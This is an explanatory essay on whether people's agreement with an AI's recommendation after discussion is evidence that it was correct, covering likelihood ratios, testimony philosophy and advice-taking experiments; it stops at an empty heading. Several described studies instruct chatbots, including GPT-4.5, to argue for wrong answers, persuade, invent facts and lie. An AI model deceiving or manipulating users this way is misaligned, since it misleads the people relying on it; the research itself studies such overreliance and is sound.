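# Is human agreement after deliberation evidence that an AI's recommendation was correct?

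## When agreement counts as evidence

People ask AI systems questions they cannot easily settle themselves, and many do not take the first reply on trust. They object, ask for reasons, check a step or talk it over, and quite often they end up accepting the answer they had doubted. Their acceptance is sometimes evidence that the answer was correct. How strong that evidence is depends on how they came to agree, and philosophers who study testimony (what people can learn from the word of others) had worked out much of the reasoning before conversational AI existed.

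Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, recorded a participant agreeing with an AI's wrong answer after discussing it. The participant answered thirty questions with two options each, most of them on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer. In the fifth, it argued for the wrong answer, as the researchers had instructed. The participant had originally chosen the correct answer but switched to the wrong one after exchanging messages with the model for a few minutes at most.

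An observer who saw only that last conversation could conclude little more than that something in it changed the participant's mind. Two other exchanges from the same experiments make it even harder to infer from agreement who was right. In one, a participant keeps a wrong answer after the model correctly explains the right one. In the other, a human advisor persuades the participant of the right answer with mistaken reasoning. The researchers could tell these cases apart because they had an answer key, a record of the correct answers that does not depend on the participants' opinions. People who ask an AI for advice usually do so because they have no such record.

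### Insight and capitulation

Agreement is *insight* when the person reaches it because they now have better grounds for the answer: they follow a step they had missed, or they find that their own objection fails. It is *capitulation* when they agree without better grounds. Capitulation can come about through *deference*, where the person adopts an answer because of who or what gave it. It can come about through *anchoring*, where an answer pulls on the person's judgement because they saw it before or while forming their own. Or it can come about through *persuasion* in a narrow sense, where the manner of the case does the work: its fluency, its confidence, its persistence. (Experimenters often use "persuasion" for any change of mind after a message, so a published persuasion rate usually mixes insight with capitulation.)

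In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) drew a closely related distinction when he asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. In direct justification, which amounts to insight, the novice comes to have good reason to believe an expert's premises and to think that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, which is a reasoned form of deference, the novice cannot judge the premises but notices that one expert rebuts every point the other makes while her own points go unanswered. The novice infers that this expert knows more and is therefore probably right. Goldman treated this inference with caution because quick and smooth replies are a poor guide to knowledge, and skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

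A person who capitulates may still be accepting a correct answer, like the participant who believed the truth because of a bad argument. So knowing whether someone agreed through insight or capitulation does not settle whether the answer is right. An outside observer needs a way to measure how much the agreement, however it arose, should change their own mind.

### The guru and the non-discriminating reflector

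Goldman supplied that measure while asking whether numbers count. Suppose a guru has followers who believe whatever the guru believes, and a thousand of them agree with the guru on some claim. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the strength of any evidence depend on a quotient: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For the belief of the guru and one follower together, the quotient is the product of two parts:

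- the chance that the guru believes the claim if it is true, divided by the chance that the guru believes it if it is false;
- the chance that the follower joins the guru when the guru is right, divided by the chance that the follower joins when the guru is wrong.

A slavish follower agrees with the AI whether its recommendation is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio for each such follower's agreement is therefore 1, so their agreement is not evidence that the recommendation was correct, however many of them there are.

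Goldman then considered a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or only 40%. If that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong, the follower contributes a factor of 1 to the likelihood ratio, so their agreement still adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. A second believer adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

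With an AI in the guru's place and its user in the follower's, the follower's part becomes the *likelihood ratio of agreement*:

P(agree | AI right) / P(agree | AI wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". Agreement supports the AI's answer if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and carries no information if the ratio is exactly 1. An observer updates by multiplying the ratio by the odds they gave beforehand that the AI was correct.

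An overall agreement rate doesn't determine the ratio between how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and its users agree with it 80% of the time. If they agree at that rate whether it is right or wrong, a user's agreement leaves the probability that the answer is right at 90%. If they accept 85% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones, agreement raises that probability to about 95.6%. If its errors are more appealing than its correct answers, so that users accept 98% of the wrong ones and 78% of the right ones, agreement lowers it to about 88%. The overall agreement rate is 80% in all three cases.

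The opinion of someone who has listened to the AI can still be evidence. Goldman described a follower who hears the guru's reasons, thinks of possible objections that the guru never considered, finds answers to them and only then agrees. The follower got the belief from the guru but could have reached a different conclusion if the guru had been wrong, so the agreement adds evidence.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett turns the same idea into a test of how far an observer could have predicted the agreement in advance. In Barnett's running example, a student called Chad copies a logic answer from a reliable classmate, Beth. If Chad copies blindly, his answer adds no evidence to hers. If he instead checks the answer, with a 50% chance of catching a mistake and no chance of spoiling a correct answer, he is twice as likely to agree when Beth is right as when she is wrong, which gives his agreement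 a likelihood ratio of 2. But if Chad only pretends to check and never changes anything, an observer who knows this learns no more than from blind copying, however much effort he put in.

Barnett considers an objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that Chad's agreement should count for something if he took care to establish that Beth was reliable before he copied her. Barnett replies that the evidence comes from Chad's assessment of Beth, not from his copying. If the observer does not yet know the result of that assessment, Chad's agreement reveals that it was favourable. If the observer already knows, the agreement is predictable and adds nothing. Chad's good opinion of Beth would support her answer just as well if he fell ill and missed the exam. By the same reasoning, if a firm's staff tested an AI tool thoroughly and now follow it, the firm has one piece of evidence for the tool,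 the test, and gains no more when staff accept its answers.

Barnett also considered the case closest to deliberation, in which Beth gives Chad an argument and Chad finds it convincing. An observer should ask how likely Chad was to be convinced if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. If Beth is so charismatic that she would have convinced him either way, his agreement adds little evidence.

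### A worked example

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on questions with two options. A person who hasn't seen the AI's answer is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. When the AI is right, this person agrees with it 70% of the time. When the AI is wrong, they agree only by making the same mistake, which happens 30% of the time. Agreement is therefore 70/30, or about 2.33, times as likely when the AI is right as when it is wrong. This raises the odds that the AI is right from 9:1 to 21:1, and the probability from 90% to about 95.5%.

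Now suppose the person discusses the question with the AI first, and ends up agreeing in 95% of the cases where it is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong. Their own answers improve a great deal. They correctly accept the AI's answer in 85.5% of all cases (95% of 90%) and correctly reject it in 4% (40% of 10%), so they are right 89.5% of the time. But the ratio of the two agreement rates has fallen to 95/60, or 1.58, so their agreement now raises the probability that the AI is right only from 90% to about 93.4%.

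| | Judges alone | After discussion | Always copies the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the AI is right | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Agrees when the AI is wrong | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 2.33 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Chance the AI is right after a yes | 95.5% | 93.4% | 90% |
| Chance the AI is right after a no | 79% | 53% | (never happens) |
| Person's own accuracy | 70% | 89.5% | 90% |

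Disagreement, by contrast, becomes stronger evidence after discussion. When people judge alone, disagreement is common and mostly reflects their own errors, so it lowers the probability that the AI is right only from 90% to about 79%. Disagreement that survives discussion is rarer. It occurs in 5% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, so it lowers the same 90% to about 53%. Deliberation can therefore improve people's answers while making their agreement less informative and their remaining disagreement more so. An organisation that counts agreements and dismisses the last few holdouts as slow learners is ignoring the more informative responses.

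Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, give a parallel case in which two experts investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. Each has an error rate of 20%, and the starting probability of sabotage is 50%. If the experts work separately and both report sabotage, the probability rises to 94%. If one of them has read the other's report first, and that halves her error rate when the report is correct and doubles it when the report is wrong, the same agreement raises the probability to 90%. If she reports sabotage after reading a colleague's report that denied it, the probability is 60%, compared with 50% when two separate experts contradict each other. If nobody knows what the colleague wrote, her report of sabotage raises the probability to 84%, compared with 80% for a separate expert's report. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in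 evidential reports*, proved that dependent reports can have such advantages over independent ones whenever reports are partial or contradict each other.

An observer who doesn't know what the AI recommended should much prefer the final answer of a person who discussed the recommendation (89.5% in the table) to that of a person who judged alone (70%). Discussion makes the person's yes weaker evidence only for an observer who has already taken the AI's recommendation into account.

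People's intuitions about this seem unreliable. Pilditch and colleagues tested 200 people in 2018. When the two reports conflicted, participants' judgements about whether independent or dependent sources gave more support matched their own stated assumptions no better than chance. They tended to prefer independent sources even when, by their own numbers, dependence helped.

The example also assumes that the errors of the person who judges alone are unrelated to the AI's, which is a generous assumption. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, point out that sources can agree because they conferred, used the same evidence, or share a background, and that the pattern of agreement may look identical in all three cases. A person who never saw the AI's answer may still have learned the subject from the same misleading textbook. If this person is still right 70% of the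 time but accepts half of the AI's errors, the ratio drops to about 1.44. Their supposedly independent yes then raises the probability that the AI is correct only to about 92.9%, less than the yes after discussion did. But Barnett notes that two people with complementary skills, who rarely err on the same questions, give more support by agreeing than two fully independent people of the same accuracy would.

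### Sensible deference

The last column of the table describes someone who simply copies the AI. This person is right 90% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than on their own and slightly more often than the person who argued with the AI. If they only want accuracy and can't spot the AI's mistakes, copying is the sensible policy. But their agreement adds no evidence for anyone who already knows what the AI said, even though their answer is usually right. Goldman makes the same point about the guru's followers, who are exactly as reliable as the guru because they believe the same things, but who provide no further grounds for those beliefs.

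Sensible deference needs a basis, and it still leaves the person some work to do. Goldman allowed that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have good reasons to think the expert has some, and that a record of past success is perhaps the best of these. Elga (2007) says in *Reflection and Disagreement* that to defer completely to an advisor's judgement is, roughly, to believe what you expect the advisor would believe if she also had your extra evidence. So a patient who knows of an allergy that the AI has not been told about should not copy its recommendation as it stands. If the patient considers the allergy and still agrees, the agreement can carry some information, because the allergy could have overturned the recommendation and did not.

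Copying may suit the person who does it but not those who later consult them. Dellsén argues that thinking for oneself is valuable mainly for people whom others might ask, because it makes a consensus among them more reliable for everyone else. In the example, a reviewer who copies the AI is half a percentage point more accurate than one who argues with it, but the organisation loses its only way to learn that this particular answer was wrong.

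### Changes of mind

So far "agreement" has meant *final agreement*, meaning that the person's answer after deliberation matches the AI's, whatever they thought before. A *switch* is the narrower case in which a person who first disagreed with the AI adopts its answer. As the worked example shows, it can be badly wrong to treat a switch as stronger evidence than agreement from the start. Stories about AI advice tend to feature switches because they seem more convincing.

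Suppose that nobody who initially agrees with the AI changes their mind during the discussion. When the AI is right, 70% of people agree from the start and another 25% switch to agreeing. When it is wrong, 30% agree from the start and another 30% switch. An observer who knows only that a person ended up agreeing should put the probability that the AI is right at 93.4%, as before. An observer who also knows that the person initially disagreed should compare 25% with 30%, a ratio of 0.83, and put the probability at about 88%. This is slightly lower than if nobody had been asked, because the initial disagreement was evidence against the answer and the switch did not fully offset it.

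A switch is stronger evidence when doubters are harder to persuade of a false answer. If the example's other numbers stay the same, a switch supports the AI's answer only if fewer than about 36% of doubters switch when that answer is wrong, and in the example 43% do. A switch is stronger evidence than agreement from the start only if fewer than about 15% switch in that case.

In the last conversation of the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model always argued against the participant's initial answer. Participants switched 76% of the time when the model argued for the truth and 82% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, a gap small enough to be due to chance. So the model had no detectable *truth advantage*, the extent to which the same advisor persuades better for a true claim than for a false one, and a participant's switch was no evidence that the model was right. The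 conditions were harsh, since the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, allowed it to invent facts, and picked questions on which participants felt unsure.

Still, some conversions deserve extra weight. In *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, Bennington (2020) argues that a change of mind is not enough by itself, but can add to an expert's testimony when it seems to rest on evidence and shows no sign of bias. Bennington's favourable example is the physicist Richard Muller, a climate change sceptic who came to accept that warming was real and that humans were its main cause. A doubtful example is the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who was criticised for going against the consensus by suggesting that an object in the solar system might be an alien craft. He may have had strong evidence, since people do not usually damage their reputations without a reason,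 or he may have wanted attention.

Bennington's conditions make sense in terms of the likelihood ratio. Evidence tends to move people towards true claims more than towards false ones, but vanity and fatigue don't. A user who gives up after the AI has repeated itself four times and a user who reruns the calculation and finds the mistake have both switched, but only the second resembles Muller.

### Why a little dissent can help

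Persistent disagreement from the only person consulted makes an AI's answer less likely to be correct. In a large group, a few dissenters can have the opposite effect. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* argues that a layperson often has more reason to believe a theory when most experts accept it and a few do not than when all of them accept it. His argument relies on a hypothesis he calls Groupthink, which is that once a majority had formed, virtually all the remaining experts adopted its view uncritically. If Groupthink is true, those remaining experts are followers in Goldman's sense, and their agreement adds no evidence. Groupthink would be expected to produce unanimity, so a few dissenters make it less likely and make the other experts' agreement better evidence.

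Unanimity also means more experts in favour, and Dellsén weighs this against the suspicion of groupthink in a toy example with 100 experts. The layperson already knows that at least 51 of them accept the theory, and gives Groupthink a probability of only 1%. Without Groupthink, each remaining expert has a 90% chance of accepting a true theory and a 10% chance of accepting a false one. Under these assumptions, the theory gets the strongest support when 95 of the 100 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, the support is much weaker, about the same as if 86 did. Even a slight suspicion of groupthink can weaken the support this much, because independent experts who are each only 90% reliable would seldom all agree.

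Dellsén states three limits on the result. It applies only to subjects on which experts could plausibly err, so it does not cover the rough shape of the Earth or the cause of tuberculosis. It is meant for laypeople who have little to go on besides expert opinion. It also depends on how likely groupthinking experts are to produce a small minority of dissenters.

That last condition matters most when everyone in the group has consulted the same AI. Barnett describes a student who rolls a die before each answer and copies Beth unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite of her answer. If Beth is right five times in six, he is right about 72% of the time and dissents from her about 17% of the time, so he looks both competent and independent. But his agreement is no evidence that Beth is right, because the roll doesn't depend on whether she is. Similarly, if a hundred users accept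 whatever the AI tells them, except for a few who misread the question or dislike computers, those few refusals would make the group look independent. Five refusals in a hundred are evidence that the answer was right only if many more people would have refused a wrong one.

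## Advice on estimates and reasoning problems

To measure how well agreement indicates that a recommendation was correct, researchers need to know the correct answers and how people responded to good and bad advice. Psychologists were collecting such data long before chatbots existed, mostly by asking people to estimate quantities such as the distance between two cities. Their usual procedure is the *judge-advisor system*, in which one person, the judge, gives a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The advisor may be a fellow participant, an expert or an algorithm, and the judge typically sees only a number, without the reasoning behind it.

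The standard measure of how far the judge moves is the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge first says 100, the advisor says 160, and the judge settles on 130. The judge has moved 30 of the 60 units towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means copying it. If the true value is 140, the judge's error has shrunk from 40 to 10, which is also smaller than the advisor's error of 20. The judge has become more accurate without understanding anything new about the quantity. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, argue that learning is a neglected advantage of taking advice. However, the weight of advice doesn't show whether a judge has learned something or only averaged the two estimates.

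If the true value is 90, the same move raises the judge's error from 10 to 40, but the weight is still 0.5. So the weight, like an overall agreement rate, does not distinguish movement towards good advice from movement towards bad advice.

Researchers who study reliance on AI have adopted this procedure. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, they use the weight of advice for answers on a continuous scale. For other answers, many use the *switch fraction*, which is how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's.

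### Why people discount advice

Most people move less than halfway toward the advice they receive. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. They treat 0.5 as the rational benchmark because the average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either one. The true average may be lower, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and because researchers normally record a zero when someone moves away from the advice.

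Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this habit *egocentric discounting*. They also found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly, and that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two explanations for discounting, which can both be true. People may anchor on their own first estimate and adjust too little. They also know their own reasons but not the advisor's. If the second explanation is right, people should discount a chatbot's advice less, because it gives reasons with every answer.

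Someone who moves a third of the way towards all advice is not telling good advice from bad, though this discounting can look like critical judgement. People did respond to how the advisor was described, moving 32% of the way when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues could establish much less about the effect of the advice's real quality. It was related to how far people moved when examined alone, but they could code it for only 35% of the results and left it out of their combined analysis. They also found that, with a neutrally described advisor, people moved 35% of the way on questions with an objective answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts, so people seem to rely on advice most where it is hardest to check.

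People take advice for reasons besides accuracy. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, trained people to different levels on a judgement task and then offered them advice. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, which suggested a reluctance to reject help. All judges took more from advisors with more experience than themselves, as they should if they wanted better answers. But experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, apparently to share responsibility for a possible error. Reluctance to reject help and a wish to share blame apply equally to right and wrong advice, so agreement that comes from them is not evidence that the advice was correct.

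Averages also hide how individuals respond to advice. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies and sorted the responses into declining the advice, adopting it outright and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, although in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. Outright adoption was fairly rare.

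Studies disagree about whether people prefer human or machine advisors. Antoniou credits the idea of *algorithm aversion*, a bias against algorithms compared with human agents, to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Other researchers have found the opposite. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, reconciles these findings by showing that the preference depends on the setting. People modestly preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by a larger margin. The preference for AI was also stronger in what people said than in what they did.

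In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Trust in an advisor is therefore a poor measure of agreement with its advice. Where trust does increase agreement, it may do so whether the advice is right or wrong.

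### Anchoring on the AI's answer

In the judge-advisor system, the judge makes an estimate first, and that estimate can act as the anchor. When people see an AI's answer before forming their own, the AI's answer can become the anchor instead. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this by giving everyone the same AI summaries and user reviews and varying only the order. Participants' attitudes and intentions to buy followed the AI summary more closely if they read it before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Since both groups had read the same material by the end, the early summary's greater influence cannot have come from better evidence.

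Not all movement towards an AI's answer is anchoring. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins examines an experiment meant to induce anchoring, in which people made predictions from facts such as parents' education and weekly hours of study. The experimenters told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose fifteen training examples that matched this figure, but its accuracy on the test set was 66.5%. Participants who relied on the AI had been misled about its accuracy, but given the evidence they had, their reliance was closer to sensible deference than to anchoring.

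A similar doubt applies to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate in view. Their final answers gave slightly more weight to their own first estimate than to the AI's. The paper treats the AI's influence as anchoring, but a judge-advisor researcher could call the same result near-ideal averaging. The influence was stronger under time pressure, which looks more like anchoring because a deadline does not make the AI more accurate. However, a hurried expert may also have reason to trust their own estimate less.

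When the correct answers are known, researchers can test whether accuracy depends on when people get the AI's help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared two ways of helping people who mark arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in sleep recordings. Some had the AI's help from the start, and others scored the recording themselves and then used the AI as a quality check. For the number of arousals counted, the later help produced about four times more improvement on the study's main measure than help from the start. It also reduced undercounting by about 24 percentage points. Timing alone made no clear difference for individual arousals. Many participants still wanted the AI from the start because it made them faster and more confident.

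### A chatbot that is right half the time

The experiments so far show people moving towards advice, but few of them randomized the advisor's accuracy. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) did so in three experiments with 1,372 people in total. They used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

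Shaw and Nave built a chatbot into the survey and gave it hidden instructions for each question. It gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation and equal confidence. Participants could consult or ignore it, and they typed their own final answers.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 worked alone. The first group opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. After consulting it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.16. If the chatbot is as likely to be wrong as right, a user's agreement raises the probability that it was right from 50% to about 54%, while a user's rejection lowers it to about 27%. Rejection shifts the probability more because users rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and only 7.3%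 of the right ones.

People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including questions on which they never opened the chat. These two figures average about 51%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time still left people slightly more accurate overall. It raised their confidence more, to an average of 77% from 65% without it. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

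The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot led people astray. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and people working alone got more than half the questions wrong. Some participants must have reached the tempting answer before the chatbot confirmed it. Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, so they could not separate these people from those who switched. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% shows that the chatbot did mislead some participants.

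It also makes a person who works alone a weaker check than one might expect. If people working alone had made only the tempting mistakes, they would have matched the chatbot's wrong answers 54.2% of the time and its right answers 45.8% of the time. Their agreement would then have a ratio of 0.85, which is slight evidence that the chatbot was wrong. The real figure depends on how many of their mistakes were the tempting ones.

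Shaw and Nave call the pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning the adoption of an AI's answer without critical evaluation. Their follow rates are consistent with surrender but cannot establish it, because a participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would also have followed the AI. They do not regard surrender as always irrational, and they accept that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy in many domains. Participants had no warning that this chatbot was wrong half the time, and many had probably used much better ones.

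Some participants were better than others at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. One user's agreement can therefore be stronger evidence than another's that the AI was correct.

The second experiment added time pressure, with 485 participants and a limit of 30 seconds per question for about half of them. The third offered some of its 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each question whether they had been right. The follow rates give these ratios:

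| Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.16 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 1.08 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.93 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 1.10 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.60 |

Under time pressure, people followed wrong advice slightly more often than correct advice, but the difference between the timed and untimed groups could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that in both groups, agreement carried almost no information about whether the advice was correct. The deadline did harm people's own reasoning. On a question they answered without the chatbot, 32.6% of timed participants were right, compared with 46.9% of untimed participants.

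Payment with feedback had a much clearer effect. Participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, up from 20.0%, and accepted slightly more of the correct advice. If a chatbot is right half the time, a user's agreement would now raise the probability of a right answer to about 62%. Agreement became better evidence because participants got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, rather than rejecting more of both. However, Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their results cannot show which of the two mattered. The results also cannot show whether feedback would keep working over repeated conversations.

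Even with payment and feedback as incentives, participants answered 64.2% correctly without the chatbot but only 45.5% when it was set to be wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each answer. The ratings were about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong, so they did not show which advice was bad. Confidence was still some guide to a person's own accuracy, since a rating 10 points higher went with 22% greater odds of a correct answer.

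### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Participants in those experiments had no separate option to decline a question, whereas people in everyday life can say they don't know the answer. The option matters because a person with no opinion who repeats the AI's answer looks like one more person who agrees with it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) always let participants decline to answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

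The researchers chose the questions and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, so that the AI would almost always be wrong, to rule out the explanation that people were relying on a good tool. Newer models often answered most of the questions correctly, although all three that the researchers tried failed on the hardest. Because of this design, the results cover only responses to wrong advice. They cannot show whether people would have accepted correct advice more readily, so they do not yield a likelihood ratio.

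In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with prepared wrong answers, these rates were 44% and 3%. Among unpaid participants in the later experiments, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants' average rating was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with access to it.

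People with access to the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out, it must have displaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given. If a firm counted how many staff agreed with the AI, its supporters would include both people who would have answered correctly without it and people who would have had no answer.

The researchers then paid participants 10 cents for a correct answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and deducted nothing for declining. In the experiment that reminded participants of these terms before every question, those with access to AI consulted it less (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3), and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among paid participants without AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking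 for it and people again almost stopped declining, so the effect is not confined to people who choose to seek help.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that people move only 39% of the way towards advice. Three differences in procedure may explain this. In the older studies, people had to give an estimate before seeing the advice, while participants in the 2026 experiments could go straight to the AI. People can also compromise on a numerical estimate, but not on a choice between a red uniform and a blue one. And in Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot explained its answers. None of these experiments separates the effects of the three differences, but the first suggests an easy safeguard, which is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's.

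### Answering first and reflecting

Designers can require people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. This is one form of *cognitive forcing*, the use of interface rules to make people think before they accept advice. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes in its review of earlier work that such rules reduce reliance on AI but can also lead people to neglect good advice.

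Lower reliance does not by itself make agreement better evidence. Suppose people accept 90% of an AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and a new rule cuts both figures by a fifth, to 72% and 64%. They now accept fewer wrong answers, but they also reject more right ones, and they are still 1.125 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. Their rejections have become weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. Before the rule, people were twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and now they are only about 1.3 times as likely.

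*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before they see an AI's output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make accountants more likely to stick with a wrong first estimate. A more certain benefit is that observers could use the record to see who agreed with the AI from the start and who switched.

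Making a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice need not take much extra time. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared radiology sessions in which the AI's findings were available from the start with sessions in which the radiologist made a provisional decision first. The provisional decision did not lengthen the task, but radiologists who had to make one found the AI's advice less useful.

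If reflection produces insight, people should also do better later without the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports an experiment in which 552 American adults practised checking health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first, another began with the evidence, and a third practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged sixteen new claims with evidence but no AI. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and the estimate slightly favoured the answer-first group.

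Evidence-first participants answered 92.1% of questions correctly while the AI was available, but only 64.3% of the questions that followed without it. The answer-first group fell from 88.6% to 69.2%. Fatigue may account for part of both drops, since the unassisted questions always came last. The AI in this experiment was always right, so the results are informative about what people learned but not about whether they would have caught an error.

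Ma and colleagues tried a more demanding kind of reflection, in which the person and the AI discuss their disagreements. Their system, Deliberative AI, combines a specialised prediction model with a language model that handles the conversation. In their test, people who had been admitted to a graduate programme predicted an applicant's chance of an offer. The person first breaks the judgement into parts, such as academic record and research ability, and states how much each part raises or lowers the applicant's chances. The AI does the same. They then discuss the parts where they disagree, and either may revise its view before the person gives a final prediction.

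Participants who used this system made more accurate decisions than those who used a conventional assistant that explained its recommendation. They were also better at accepting the AI's advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. That kind of change could make agreement better evidence that the AI was right, but the findings are preliminary. Ma and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and they deliberately included difficult cases on which people and the AI were each right only about 50–55% of the time.

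The point-by-point record could help an observer tell whether a participant gained an insight or just gave in. A participant who raises their estimate of an applicant's research ability after discussing a publication has given a reason for their new prediction, while one who adopts the AI's overall figure without changing their estimate of any part has not. But the AI can also change its recommendation, so the two may end up agreeing even though the participant never changed their prediction. An observer would have to check the AI's first recommendation before counting such a case as human agreement with the AI.

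## Conversations with an advisor that is always wrong

People who use the same AI every day could learn how far to trust it. If they followed reliable systems and resisted unreliable ones, their agreement would become better evidence that a recommendation was correct. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Each participant had five conversations in a row with the same advisor. In the first four, the advisor was right every time, half the time or never.

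Fifteen of the thirty questions were about physics, six about probability, five about general facts and four about logic. The researchers wanted questions that people find hard and feel unsure about. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Only 19% knew that the water level in a swimming pool falls if someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the pool.

Each participant answered all thirty questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. In the first two experiments, the first four conversations covered the participant's two most confident correct answers and two most confident wrong answers. The advisor argued for the participant's answer in two of these conversations and against it in the other two. A *helpful* advisor argued for the correct answer all four times, a *mixed* advisor twice and an *unhelpful* advisor never.

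The advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. Its instructions were to persuade the participant, to lie if that helped, and never to change its position. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. They could talk for up to five minutes, but the average conversation in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes.

For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose at random whether to use a question the participant had got right or one they had got wrong, then picked the question of that type that the participant was least sure of. The advisor always argued against the participant's answer, so it was right about half the time, whatever its record, and anyone who ended up agreeing with it had changed their answer.

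Some people would have switched answers anyway, because they had been guessing. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence as a fraction. The chance therefore falls from one half for someone with no confidence to zero for someone who is certain. Confidence on these questions averaged 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. This baseline helps to show whether the advisor influenced anyone, but it doesn't help to show whether the advice was correct.

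### Learning from feedback

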